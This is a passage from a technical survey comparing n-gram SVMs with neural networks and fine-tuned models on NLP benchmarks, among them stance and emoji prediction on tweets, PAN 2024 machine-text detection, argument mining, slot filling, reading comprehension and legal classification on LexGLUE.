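Both scores look less impressive when compared with 65.22, the score of a program that ignores the tweet and always gives the most common label for the target. Only five of the 19 teams beat it. The pooled score favours this program because most tweets about climate change are in favour and most about the other four targets are against, so the target alone often predicts the label. Averaging the five targets' separate scores removes this advantage. The table shows the pooled score and this average, then splits the pooled score by whether the tweet gives an opinion about the target or about something else.

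| System | Pooled | Mean of five targets | Opinion about the target | Opinion about something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 65.22 | 40.09 | 71.27 | 41.33 |
| Organisers' n-gram SVM | 68.98 | 58.01 | 74.54 | 43.20 |
| MITRE (recurrent networks) | 67.82 | 56.03 | 72.49 | 44.48 |
| pkudblab (convolutional network) | 67.33 | 58.57 | 71.07 | 46.66 |
| JU_NLP (SVM) | 60.60 | 43.86 | 62.55 | 49.34 |

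The convolutional network from the team pkudblab has a slightly higher mean score across five targets than the organisers' SVM. Its advantage comes mainly from climate change, where it scored 52.69 and the SVM 42.35, but the test set has only about 11 tweets that oppose that target. Without climate change, the SVM leads by almost two points, though neither ranking is very secure.

The last column reverses the result between the SVM and MITRE, with the SVM 1.28 points behind. It covers the roughly one third of tweets that express an opinion about something other than the target, like the one that praises Jeb Bush when the question is about Donald Trump. MITRE's lead is weak evidence that recurrent networks are better at this kind of inference, because the highest score in the column belongs to another SVM, from a team that finished fourteenth overall. Few systems did well on these tweets,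 and most scored within a few points of the program that ignores the tweet.

The organisers' SVM seems to have learned which words and phrases go with each side of each debate. A single SVM trained on all five targets together had about five times as much data as each of the SVMs trained on one target, yet scored only 62.06. Sentiment alone is also not enough to identify stance. Sobhani, Mohammad and Kiritchenko calculated in *Detecting Stance in Tweets And Analyzing its Interaction with Sentiment* that a program that knew the true sentiment of every tweet, and converted it to stance in the best way for each target, would score 57.20.

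Knowledge of this kind does not carry over to a new debate. In a second part of the contest, the target was Donald Trump, and the teams had no labelled tweets about him. The SVM trained on the other five targets scored 28.43, slightly worse than always answering "against" (29.72). The team pkudblab used keyword rules to label tweets about Trump automatically, trained a convolutional network on them, and scored 56.28. The rules may have contributed more to this score than the network, since an SVM could have learned from the same tweets.

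Sobhani and colleagues later raised the linear SVM's score on the original five targets to 70.32 by adding the average of each tweet's word vectors, which they had learned from unlabelled tweets on the same subjects. The classifier is still linear, but some of its features are learned rather than engineered. Adding features from hand-made lists of positive and negative words to the n-grams alone lowered the score from 68.98 to 66.81.

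### Predicting emoji

A shortage of labelled data could explain why networks did badly on stance. It is a less obvious explanation for the results of the emoji contest in *SemEval 2018 Task 2* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2018), because tweets with emoji come with their own labels. The organisers removed the emoji from each tweet and asked programs to guess it from the 20 most common in English or 19 in Spanish. They provided 500,000 English and 100,000 Spanish tweets for training. Most of the 49 teams in the English contest used neural networks.

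A linear SVM won SemEval-2018 Task 2 in both English and Spanish. The system, described in *Tübingen-Oslo at SemEval-2018 Task 2* (Çöltekin and Rama, 2018), used sequences of up to six characters and up to four words, with TF-IDF weights and no outside data. In English, its macro-F1 was 35.99, just ahead of a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors and several outside word lists, which scored 35.36. In Spanish, it scored 22.36, and the next two systems, also SVMs, scored 18.73 and 18.18. Only five systems beat the organisers' fastText baseline in Spanish, and none was a neural network.

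The organisers ranked teams by macro-F1 because some emoji were far more common than others. The red heart alone accounted for 21.6% of the English test tweets. If they had ranked by accuracy, the SVM would have lost first place in English to a system that combined boosted trees with a recurrent network, which got 47.46% of the tweets right compared with 47.09% for the SVM. In Spanish the SVM would still have come first, but by only four tweets in 10,000, a much smaller margin than it had on macro-F1, and its nearest rival was also an SVM. The SVMs were competitive on both measures, and no purely neural system came first on either.

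Some emoji tend to appear with particular words, such as "Christmas", that an n-gram classifier can easily pick up. The best F1 that any team achieved in English was 73.6 for the Christmas tree and 64.7 for the US flag, although each appeared in fewer than 4% of tweets. No system did well on emoji that people add to almost any cheerful remark, such as the winking face with its tongue out, for which the best F1 was 9.0.

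### Why the networks lost

In these contests, a short stretch of text, such as a regional spelling, a slogan or a seasonal word, often indicates the right answer. These cues suit a linear classifier because each one is evidence regardless of the rest of the sentence. Convolutional networks can also detect them, so the cues explain why SVMs did well but not why the networks did worse.

Martinc and Pollak think that TF-IDF weighting may be the reason. A network trains on small batches of texts, so it has no direct measure of how rare a letter sequence is in the whole collection. TF-IDF provides this measure before training begins. They tested the two inputs of their hybrid separately, keeping the final layers the same. On the 2017 language data, the convolutional input alone scored 89.35 and the n-gram input alone 91.99. On a much smaller set of 7,619 Arabic transcripts, the scores were 39.7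 and 51.8. The n-gram input was clearly better, but the results don't show that its weighting made the difference, because Martinc and Pollak did not report a version with unweighted counts.

Another possibility is that the networks needed more examples, because they had to learn which sequences mattered as well as how much weight to give them. Çöltekin and Rama examined this by training their SVM and a recurrent network on increasing amounts of the English emoji data, up to about 435,000 tweets. The network improved with more data, but the SVM was still ahead at the largest size. If the network could catch up, it would need more data than most labelled collections contain.

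Çöltekin and Rama also ask why most papers, unlike theirs, report that neural networks beat linear models. They and others had found linear models ahead in several tasks, including native language identification (guessing a writer's first language from a text in another language). They argue that the disagreement is partly because the linear baseline in those other papers usually has only single words as features, not sequences of words or characters.

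In the stance contest, the organisers' SVM beat MITRE's recurrent networks only because it used more than single words as features. With single words alone it scored 63.31, below both MITRE and a program that ignores the tweet. Adding longer n-grams and character n-grams raised its score by 5.67 points to 68.98, which was 1.16 points above MITRE's.

However, the networks differed from the SVMs in more than overall accuracy. In Çöltekin and Rama's emoji experiments, exactly one of the two models was right on 17% of the English tweets and 20% of the Spanish ones. Martinc and Pollak's hybrid also did better with convolutional layers and n-grams together than with n-grams alone on five of the six language groups, so the convolutional layers evidently captured something that the n-grams missed. Adding them slightly lowered the score on the Arabic transcripts, though.

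### The same tweets after pretraining

None of the contests above included a fine-tuned model like BERT. In *TweetEval*, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) tested one, RoBERTa, on stance and emoji, along with five other tasks on tweets. They compared it with a recurrent network and an SVM that used word and character n-grams, giving each the same training data. They also tested a version of RoBERTa that they had trained further on 60 million unlabelled tweets. The table shows the test-set scores, averaged over three runs for each RoBERTa model. The tasks use slightly different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

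| Task | SVM | Recurrent network | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with more tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 67.3 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Emoji | 29.3 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Irony | 61.7 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Sentiment | 62.9 | 58.3 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Emotion | 64.7 | 66.0 | 76.1 | 78.5 |
| Hate speech | 36.7 | 52.6 | 46.6 | 52.3 |
| Offensive language | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

On stance and emoji, the SVM again beats the recurrent network, by 7.9 and 4.6 points, so a few weak entries alone don't explain the contest results. RoBERTa narrowly beats the SVM on both tasks. On stance, the ordinary version leads by 0.7 points, which is less than the typical variation between its own runs. Further training on tweets widens the lead to 2.0 points on stance and 2.1 on emoji.

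On their own, the stance and emoji contests give a much too favourable picture of how n-gram SVMs do on tweets in general. Among the other tasks in the table, the best RoBERTa model leads the SVM by almost 10 points on sentiment, 14 on emotion, and 28 on offensive language. The SVM may have failed on offensive language, since fastText, another linear method, scored 73.4 there.

The emoji scores in the table are also lower than those from the contest because Twitter's rules limited Barbieri and colleagues to 45,000 training tweets. The contest-winning SVM, trained on more than ten times as many, scored 35.99, well above RoBERTa's 31.4 here. This shows that a large labelled collection could help more than pretraining of this kind, but not that the SVM would win with equal data. RoBERTa is now a small, old model, so the table probably understates what fine-tuning can achieve.

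### Detecting machine-written text

N-gram classifiers have also done well at PAN, a long-running series of contests on forensic questions about texts. According to Martinc and Pollak's list, linear classifiers with n-gram features won its contests to guess an author's age, gender or other traits every year from 2014 to 2017. In 2017, the best entry with a deep neural network came fourth.

In 2024, PAN turned to detecting text written by language models. The organisers collected 1,359 US news articles published before the release of GPT-3.5, used GPT-4 Turbo to summarise them, and used 13 language models to write new articles from the summaries. Each test item paired a human-written article with a machine-written one, and programs had to pick the human-written one.

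*BaselineAvengers at PAN 2024* (Lorenz, Aygüler and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition entry that began as a programming assignment in an introductory university course. It used a linear SVM whose features were single words with TF-IDF weights. The SVM scored each of the two articles separately, and the program then combined the scores. The entry averaged 0.969 over five measures, compared with 0.965 for Binoculars, the organisers' best baseline. This put it in the top quarter of submissions, the best 5% of which scored 0.989 or more.

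Binoculars uses language models to measure how predictable a text is, and it needs no labelled examples. The SVM was trained on labelled articles from the same collection as the test articles, and its lead of 0.004 is small given that advantage. Binoculars scored 0.957 against the SVM's 0.923 on the Brier measure, which rewards a program for being confident only when it is right. This contradicts the statement by Lorenz and colleagues that their SVM beat every baseline on every measure.

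The evidence that the SVM is better is stronger on altered texts. The organisers made versions of the test set with, for example, a different text encoding or articles cut to 35 words. Across ten of these versions, the SVM had a median score of 0.969 and a low of 0.832, while Binoculars had a median of 0.844 and a low of 0.342.

Lorenz and colleagues also looked at which words their classifiers relied on. The SVM gave large weights to "significant", "importance", "despite", "emphasized" and "conclusion" as signs of a language model. In the Naive Bayes classifier, the clearest signs of a human author included "told", "says" and the names of weekdays. Some of these words probably reflect a formal style that language models shared in 2024, but the weekdays may reflect how the organisers made the data. Reporters say when things happened, while the models wrote from summaries that may have left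 the days out. If so, weekdays would not necessarily help the classifier with essays or emails.

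## Tasks with structured inputs and outputs

In most of the contests above, a program gave each text a single label. To map out an argument, a program has to label what kind of statement each clause makes and which statements support which others, and some combinations of these labels make no sense. A linear model can do this if it scores whole sets of labels together.

### Scoring a whole answer

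Niculae, Park and Cardie (2017), in *Argument Mining with Structured SVMs and RNNs*, worked with public comments on proposed debt collection rules. One commenter argued that "No calls to employers should be allowed" because such calls put the debtor's job at risk.

Call the demand *a* and the reason *b*. Suppose each is either a policy (a call for some action) or a value judgement, and the only possible link runs from *b* to *a*, meaning that *b* supports *a*. Suppose also that a model gives the parts of the answer these scores:

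- 1.2 if *a* is a policy, 0 if it is a value judgement
- 0.6 if *b* is a policy, 0.4 if it is a value judgement
- −0.2 if there is a link, 0 if there is none
- a further 0.9 if a value judgement supports a policy

An answer's score is the sum of its parts' scores. One of the eight possible answers breaks the strictest rules that Niculae and colleagues tried, under which a statement can't support a more objective one. They rank policies as less objective than value judgements, so a policy can't support a value judgement. The first row of the table is the correct answer.

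| *a* | *b* | Link | Score | Mistakes | Score plus mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy | value | yes | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| policy | policy | no | 1.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| policy | value | no | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| policy | policy | yes | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| value | policy | no | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| value | value | no | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| value | value | yes | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| value | policy | yes | illegal | – | – |

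If a program chose each label separately, it would call *b* a policy, because 0.6 beats 0.4, and leave out the link, because 0 beats −0.2. Picking the answer with the highest total gets everything right, because the 0.9 for a value judgement supporting a policy outweighs the two 0.2 differences combined.

To train such a model, Niculae and colleagues use the structured hinge loss. The ordinary hinge loss asks for a margin of 1 between the score and the boundary. The structured version asks the correct answer to beat every other answer by a margin that grows with the number of mistakes in the other answer:

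loss = max over y′ of [ f(x, y′) + ρ(y, y′) ] − f(x, y)

Here x is the document, y is the correct answer, f is the total score, and ρ is the penalty for the mistakes in y′, which ranges over all possible answers, including the correct one. With a penalty of one point per mistake, the highest value in the last column is 3.8, so the loss is 3.8 − 2.3 = 1.5. The model already picks the correct answer, but not by a large enough margin. To reduce the loss, training raises the weights behind the parts that only the correct answer has, such as the link, and lowers the weights behind the parts that only its rival has. Both answers call *a* a policy, so this comment does not change the weights for *a*.

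Niculae and colleagues penalize a missed link by more than one point, in proportion to how rare links are. Otherwise, a model could keep its losses low by predicting very few links.

Listing every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as comments get longer. A comment with six statements of five possible types has about 17 trillion, counting every possible set of links. Niculae and colleagues instead search with an algorithm called AD³, which splits the problem into small overlapping pieces, solves each one, and adjusts the solutions until they match where the pieces overlap. AD³ can return fractions of a link, but after about 15 rounds of training, more than 99% of searches returned only whole links. An answer with only whole links is guaranteed to be the highest-scoring one.

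In this procedure, a neural network can score the parts instead of a linear model, without changing the search or the loss. Niculae and colleagues tried both kinds of model with both kinds of training, so their results separate the effect of the model from the effect of the loss.

### Argument mining with two models and two losses

The first collection, CDCP, has 731 comments on debt collection with about 4,700 statements of five types: references, testimony, facts, value judgements and policies. Only 1,300 of the 43,000 possible pairs of statements are linked, and 28% of the comments have no links at all. The task is hard for people too. Agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 on the types and only 0.44 on the links.

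The second collection, UKP, has 402 argumentative essays with about 6,100 statements, each a major claim, a claim or a premise. Links are much more common here, joining 17% of the possible pairs. They are also more restricted, since they stay within a paragraph and form trees in which each statement supports or attacks at most one other.

The SVM had roughly 7,000 features for statements and 2,100 for pairs, nearly all copied from an earlier system by Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych. They include single words, pairs of grammatically related words, the statement's position, verb tense, lists of signal words, and the nouns that two statements share. They also include averaged word vectors, so a few features are learned. The recurrent network started from pretrained word vectors and had no engineered features.

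Each model came in three versions. The basic version scores which types of statement tend to support which. The full version also scores pairs of neighbouring links, such as two reasons for the same claim, and allows only certain patterns of links. Links in the essays must form trees. In the comments, if one statement supports a second and the second supports a third, the first must also support the third. The strict version adds rules about types, like the one in the example.

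For comparison, Niculae and colleagues trained both models with an ordinary hinge loss on each label separately. The full and strict versions of these models apply the rules only when choosing the final answer. The table gives F1 scores for links, macro-F1 for statement types, and the mean of the two.

| Model | Comments: links | types | mean | Essays: links | types | mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
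| SVM, separate labels, basic | 22.0 | 72.7 | 47.4 | 55.8 | 73.5 | 64.7 |
| SVM, separate labels, full | 21.9 | 72.7 | 47.3 | 59.7 | 73.5 | 66.6 |
| SVM, separate labels, strict | 23.8 | 72.0 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| Network, separate labels, basic | 9.9 | 71.8 | 40.8 | 44.8 | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Network, separate labels, full | 12.8 | 63.2 | 38.0 | 43.8 | 70.9 | 57.4 |
| Network, separate labels, strict | 12.8 | 63.2 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
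| SVM, structured loss, basic | 24.7 | 71.6 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 77.2 | 67.1 |
| SVM, structured loss, full | 25.1 | 73.5 | 49.3 | 60.1 | 77.6 | 68.9 |
| SVM, structured loss, strict | 26.7 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 77.3 | 67.1 |
| Network, structured loss, basic | 14.4 | 72.7 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| Network, structured loss, full | 14.6 | 52.4 | 33.5 | 50.4 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| Network, structured loss, strict | 10.5 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 50.1 | 79.3 | 64.7 |

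On the essays, the network did poorly when it learned each label separately. Its full version averaged 57.4, compared with 66.6 for the SVM. The structured loss raised the network to 63.6, and in the strict version it came within 2.4 points of the SVM. It had the best score for statement types, 79.3, but trailed by about ten points on links.

The full structured SVM outscored a network trained in the usual way by 11.5 points, but the engineered features don't account for all of that gap. More than half of it disappears when the network has the same loss and the same rules. In the basic version, the loss alone raised the network's mean by only 0.3.

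The SVM depended less on structured training. Applying the tree rule to separately trained SVMs raised their link score on the essays from 55.8 to 59.7, and the strict version reached 60.3, slightly higher than any structured model. The structured loss did improve the full SVM's score on statement types, from 73.5 to 77.6. It also helped when two statements support the same third one. The full structured SVM had an F1 of 53 on these patterns, against 47 for the basic structured version.

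On the comments, by contrast, the full network's mean fell from 38.0 to 33.5 under the structured loss, mostly because of how macro-F1 weights rare classes. The test comments contain only one reference, and macro-F1 gives it as much weight as all 491 value judgements together. The full structured network misclassified it and so scored zero for the class. Without references, its score for types is 65.5, up from 62.3 with separate labels and close to the full structured SVM's 66.8.

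The network does have trouble with links in the comments, however. The test set has 272 links. The strict structured network predicted only 52, of which about a third were right, so it found perhaps 17. The separately trained strict SVM predicted far too many, 796, with a precision of 16%. All these figures come from a single run on the test set, so differences of a point or two don't mean much.

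Neither model is near the state of the art now, as fine-tuned language models had taken the lead on both collections by 2025. *AMELIA* (2025) lists structured SVMs and recurrent networks among the early approaches to argument mining, and reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B improved the model's results on all eight tasks tested. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) argues that the leading models learn datasets rather than arguments, so high scores may overstate what such systems can do.

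### Giving each part of the input a role

In slot filling, a program fills in missing database entries, such as the founders of Apple, by searching a large collection of texts. It must judge whether a sentence that mentions both Apple and Steve Jobs states that Jobs founded the company. The output is a plain yes or no, but the two names have fixed roles in the input.

Adel and colleagues gave their linear SVM separate word features for the text before the first name, between the names and after the second name. They also built two convolutional networks that divided the sentence in the same way, one after the convolutional layer and the other before it. The networks had the same number of parameters, but on the development data the one that divided the sentence after convolution averaged an F1 of 0.55, and the one that divided it before averaged 0.60. The SVM averaged 0.62. When the network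 divided the sentence therefore mattered more than the choice between the better network and the SVM.

There was little hand-labelled training data, so Adel and colleagues took known facts from the Freebase database and labelled sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact as statements of that fact. Many such sentences don't state the fact, so they used SVMs to filter out examples that looked mislabelled. This may have slightly favoured the linear SVM, since the remaining examples were those whose labels matched another SVM's classifications.

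The table shows F1 scores on the 2014 test data for ten of the 24 slots, including scores for a method that looks for fixed phrase patterns. The last column is a weighted average of the three methods' scores.

| Slot | Patterns | SVM | Network | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's other names | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Spouse | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Children | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
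| Date of birth | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Cause of death | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Origin | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Schools attended | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Organisation's founders | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Headquarters | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Subsidiaries | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean of all 24 slots | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The SVM beat the network on 14 slots and lost on 10, even though only the network had word vectors. Adel and colleagues think the SVM's skip n-grams made up for the lack of word vectors by matching phrases even when they contain extra words, and that the SVM may also have needed less data.

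They correctly attribute the combination's success to the methods' complementary strengths, but the patterns' strengths mattered most. Almost three quarters of the combination's improvement over the SVM comes from two slots, other names and spouse, where the patterns did far better than both trained models.

The combination could also give too much weight to the wrong model. Adel and colleagues set its weights for each slot on data from 2012 and 2013, where the SVM was better than the network at recognising causes of death. On the 2014 data the network was much better, but the combination did not benefit. They suspect that many such shifts occurred because the mix of texts changed, with the share of news falling from 87.5% to 73.4%.

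The setup of the task affected scores more than the choice of model. Adel and Schütze (2019), in *Type-aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Slot Filling*, compared using a separate yes-or-no classifier for each slot with using a single classifier that chose among all the relations. With separate classifiers, the linear SVM averaged 0.48 over 22 slots and the network averaged 0.45. With a single classifier, the SVM fell to 0.37, or 0.38 with a loss that trains all the classes together, while the network fell to 0.40 and so outperformed the SVM.

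A likely reason is that the yes-or-no classifier for dates of birth received only sentences containing a person and a date, while the single classifier had to distinguish dates of birth from places of birth, which people mention in much the same words. Adel and Schütze tried to restore the missing type information with a structured output layer that predicted the types of the two names and the relation between them together, but this raised the network's score only to 0.41. The two set-ups also used different negative examples, so the lost restriction on types may not explain the whole drop.

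The networks did improve a complete slot-filling system. On the 2015 contest data, patterns and yes-or-no SVMs had a micro-F1 of 19.3, and adding yes-or-no networks raised this to 21.4. The best version, with the single classifiers and a network trained jointly on types and relations, reached 22.2. The contest's winner scored 31.1, and Adel and Schütze suspect that its advantage came mainly from hand-labelled training data.

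### Questions with candidate answers

A reading test also has parts with fixed roles. In 2015, DeepMind built a very large one from CNN and Daily Mail online articles, which came with bullet-point summaries. Each question is a bullet point with one name blanked out, and the program has to find the missing name in the article. Markers such as "@entity4" replace all the names, so general knowledge about the people is no help. Articles mention 26 of these entities on average.

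In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) described each candidate entity with eight kinds of feature and trained a program to rank the correct entity first. With all eight, the program answered 67.1% of the CNN development questions correctly. They also removed one kind at a time to see which mattered.

| Feature of the candidate | Accuracy without it |
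|---|---|
| Whether it occurs in the article | 67.1 |
| Whether it occurs in the question | 67.0 |
| How often it occurs in the article | 63.7 |
| Where it first occurs | 65.9 |
| Whether the one or two words beside it match those beside the blank | 60.5 |
| How close the question's other words are to it | 65.4 |
| Whether it shares a sentence with an entity or verb from the question | 66.0 |
| Whether it has the same grammatical relation to the same word as the blank | 65.6 |

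Removing the first feature changes nothing because every candidate comes from the article. The most useful feature compares only the words right next to the candidate with those right next to the blank.

On the CNN test questions, the ranker scored 67.9%, compared with 63.8% for the best of DeepMind's networks. On the Daily Mail questions, it narrowly lost, 68.3% to 69.0%. The ranker looks linear because Chen and colleagues write its ranking rule as a weighted sum of features, but they trained it with LambdaMART, which builds boosted trees, so the CNN result is not a win for a linear classifier.

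The paper that reported the feature-based classifier's lead also reported a neural network that outperformed it. Chen and colleagues based this network on one of DeepMind's, which had scored 63.0% on CNN. Theirs scored 72.7% on CNN and 76.0% on the Daily Mail. Both networks use attention, which means they compare the question with each word of the article and give more weight to the words that seem relevant.

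Chen and colleagues had replaced the original network's formula for relevance with a simpler one, removed a layer, and allowed only entities from the article as answers. They believe only the new formula mattered much. If so, restricting the answers added little, unlike the rules in argument mining. The original network may already have learned to choose entities from the article.

They then sorted 100 CNN questions by hand to see where the two systems differed. Both systems correctly answered all 13 questions whose wording closely matched the article. Where the article paraphrased the question, the network got 39 of 41 right and the ranker 32. Where the article gave only partial clues, the network got 17 of 19 and the ranker 14. So the network's advantage lay mostly in recognising that different words meant the same thing, which word features do poorly, as described earlier. Another 25 questions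 contained processing errors or were too ambiguous for people to answer confidently, which limits how well any system can do on this dataset.

Answering questions from a database shows a similar pattern. To answer "Where was Sasha Vujacic born?", a program can find the name in the question, match it to an entry in Freebase, work out that the question asks for a place of birth, and look up that place. In *Strong Baselines for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Mohammed, Shi and Lin (2017) built each step separately, so they could replace a neural part with a non-neural one and see how much worse the system performed.

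To find the name without a neural network, they used a conditional random field, which extends logistic regression to score whole sequences of tags, as the sequence version of Collobert and colleagues' network did. Its training uses probabilities of whole sequences, whereas the structured hinge loss uses margins. They used logistic regression to predict the relation. The table gives the share of test questions for which the whole system found both the right entry and relation.

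| Finding the name | Predicting the relation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Recurrent network | 74.9 |
| Conditional random field | Recurrent network | 73.7 |
| Recurrent network | Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 68.3 |
| Conditional random field | Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 67.3 |
| Conditional random field | Logistic regression, word vectors and relation words | 69.9 |

Replacing the network that finds the name lowered the score by 1.2 points, and replacing the one that identifies the relation lowered it by 6.6. Finding a name depends largely on local cues, but people can ask for a place of birth in many ways, so it makes sense that the network helped more with the relation. Word vectors recovered some of the loss. Mohammed and colleagues point out that the version with word vectors still benefits from neural networks, and that only the version with TF-IDF features and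 no recurrent network does not rely on them at all.

The structure of the database also made up for some of the weaker classifier's errors. For each question, the system considered 50 possible entries and five possible relations, and discarded every pair that did not exist in Freebase. On validation questions, logistic regression with TF-IDF features ranked the correct relation first 72.4% of the time, about ten percentage points below the recurrent network, but ranked it in the top five 87.6% of the time. If the classifier's top choice did not exist for an entry, the system could use a lower-ranked relation.

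The version without any neural parts beat the first neural system for this dataset, which had scored 62.7%. It scored well below the best neural results of the time, which reached 77.0%, excluding a reported 86.8% that Mohammed and colleagues could not reproduce. They conclude that neural networks had brought real progress, but much less than earlier papers had suggested.

### Telling two words apart

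In another SemEval contest from 2018, programs had to predict whether an attribute distinguishes one word from another. "Wool" distinguishes lambs from cattle, but "rails" does not distinguish a train from a subway. The order of the words matters because the attribute must belong to the first and not the second.

*SUNNYNLP at SemEval-2018 Task 10* (Lai, Leung and Leung, 2018) describes the winning system, an SVM with a non-linear (radial basis function) kernel. Its features combined similarities between word vectors with counts from Probase, a huge collection of "is a" statements taken from the web, such as "lemon is a yellow food", which suggests that lemons are yellow. The SVM's F1 was 0.754, compared with 0.674 for logistic regression on the same features, so the non-linear kernel improved F1 by up to eight points. With the Probase counts alone, however, logistic regression scored 0.717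 and the SVM 0.691.

With better features, a linear classifier came close to the winner. In *Luminoso at SemEval-2018 Task 10*, Speer and Lowry-Duda (2018) describe a linear SVM with only 15 features, which drew on dictionary entries, Wikipedia introductions, two-word phrases in books and ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. Each feature measures how strongly the attribute goes with the first word, minus how strongly it goes with the second. The subtraction builds the structure of the question into the features, so the classifier doesn't have to learn it. This may be why the kernels and small neural networks they also tried brought no improvement.

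They used the same reasoning to correct the weights. Every feature should count in favour of "yes", so a negative weight could only come from quirks of the training data. After training, they set all negative weights to zero, which left 12 features in use and improved the validation score. They preferred this to retraining without those features, because the remaining features would then have fitted the quirks instead. The features left with no weight included the "has a" relation, which they had used to explain the task with the example that a frog has legs and a snail doesn't.

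The corrected SVM scored 0.737 on the test set, with a standard error of 0.009. It has no official place because Speer and Lowry-Duda accidentally submitted their answers to the validation questions and sent the right file only after the results came out. In November 2024, the top three scores on CodaLab's *SemEval 2018 Task 10 Capturing Discriminative Attributes* leaderboard were 0.76, 0.74 and 0.73. Stepanjans and Freitas (2019), in *Identifying and Explaining Discriminative Attributes*, later scored 0.69 with a system that looks up attributes in dictionary definitions, image descriptions and ConceptNet, and can give a reason for each answer.

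Most of Luminoso's 15 features were unnecessary. A rule with a single feature scored 0.736 on the test set, almost the same as the full classifier. The rule takes the similarity between the attribute's word vector and the first word's, subtracts the similarity between the attribute's and the second word's, and answers "yes" if the difference is more than 0.0961. Speer and Lowry-Duda suspect that the extra features mainly gave them more chances to overfit the validation data. Eleven of those features came from a model that took about four days to train on a graphics card, and adding them to the single feature never helped on the test set. The word vectors themselves were learned from large amounts of text as well as from ConceptNet, so the system had nearly all of its knowledge before the linear classifier was trained.

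## Labelled data, document length and pretraining

Whether a linear classifier or a neural network performs better can depend on pretraining, how much of each document the model takes as input, and how many labelled examples it is trained on. In the contest on telling two words apart, pretrained word vectors contributed most to the results.

### How much of the document the model reads

The legal benchmark LexGLUE is useful for studying the effect of document length because its texts range from single clauses to court opinions of several thousand words. In the ECtHR tasks, a classifier reads the facts of a case and predicts which articles the European Court of Human Rights found violated (A) or treated as allegedly violated (B). In SCOTUS, it predicts the issue area of a US Supreme Court opinion; in EUR-LEX, the subjects of a European law; in LEDGAR, the topic of a contract provision; and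 in UNFAIR-ToS, the kinds of unfair term in a website's terms of service.

The table shows micro-F1. The SVM and BERT scores come from runs by Lin and colleagues. The last column gives the score Chalkidis and colleagues published for the better of two BERT models pretrained on legal text.

| Task | Words per text | SVM | SVM, adjusted thresholds | BERT, first 512 tokens | BERT, in segments | Legal BERT |
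|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A) | 1,662 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| ECtHR (B) | 1,662 | 72.8 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| SCOTUS | 6,860 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 70.8 | 76.6 |
| EUR-LEX | 1,204 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 70.8 | – | 72.1 |
| LEDGAR | 113 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 | – | 88.3 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 33 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 95.4 | – | 96.0 |

Lin and colleagues' first BERT runs scored lower than the SVM on the human rights tasks because their input was limited to 512 tokens. The facts of a case average 1,662 words, so BERT processed less than a third of a typical case.

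Chalkidis and colleagues cut each document into as many as 64 segments of up to 128 tokens. BERT turned each segment into a vector, and a small extra network combined the vectors before the final classification. The same procedure raised Lin and colleagues' scores by 8.3 and 9.0 points. They also copied some other training settings, but those probably mattered little, because they added only 1.1 points on LEDGAR, where the texts are too short to need segments.

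Reading more of a document doesn't always help. In 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic, about a quarter of the posts exceed 512 tokens. A tuned BERT that read only the beginnings scored 85.6, one that read the posts in segments scored 84.9, and the SVM scored 85.3. A post's topic is usually clear early on, whereas the fact that decides a human rights case can come anywhere, which may explain why reading more didn't help here.

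SCOTUS has by far the longest texts, yet splitting them into segments raised BERT's score by only 3.7 points and left it 7.3 points behind the SVM. The segments together hold at most 8,192 tokens, so the longest opinions are still cut off, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Longformer and BigBird, two pretrained models designed for long inputs, scored only 72.9 and 72.8 in the published results, little better than the 71.6 of RoBERTa, which has the same input limit as BERT.

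Some of the gap comes from labelled data, because only the SVMs had trained on the validation texts. When Lin and colleagues retrained the 512-token version of BERT with those texts added, its score rose from 67.1 to 71.4 on SCOTUS and from 70.8 to 75.6 on EUR-LEX. They write that their conclusions stay the same, which is true for SCOTUS. On EUR-LEX, however, the retrained BERT beats even the SVM with adjusted thresholds on micro-F1, but has a lower macro-F1 (59.2 against 62.7).

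Adjusting the thresholds helped the SVM most where labels are rare. On ECtHR (A), it raised macro-F1 from 53.1 to 64.9, slightly above the published 63.6 for BERT. In an earlier study of the same benchmark, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Baseline*, Clavié and Alphonsus (2021) found that BERT's lead over their SVMs on the human rights tasks was larger in macro-F1 than in micro-F1, and concluded that pretrained models need fewer examples of a label. At least on ECtHR (A), most of that advantage disappears when the SVM's thresholds are adjusted. On ECtHR (B), BERT keeps a lead of almost five points.

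### What the model learned before the task

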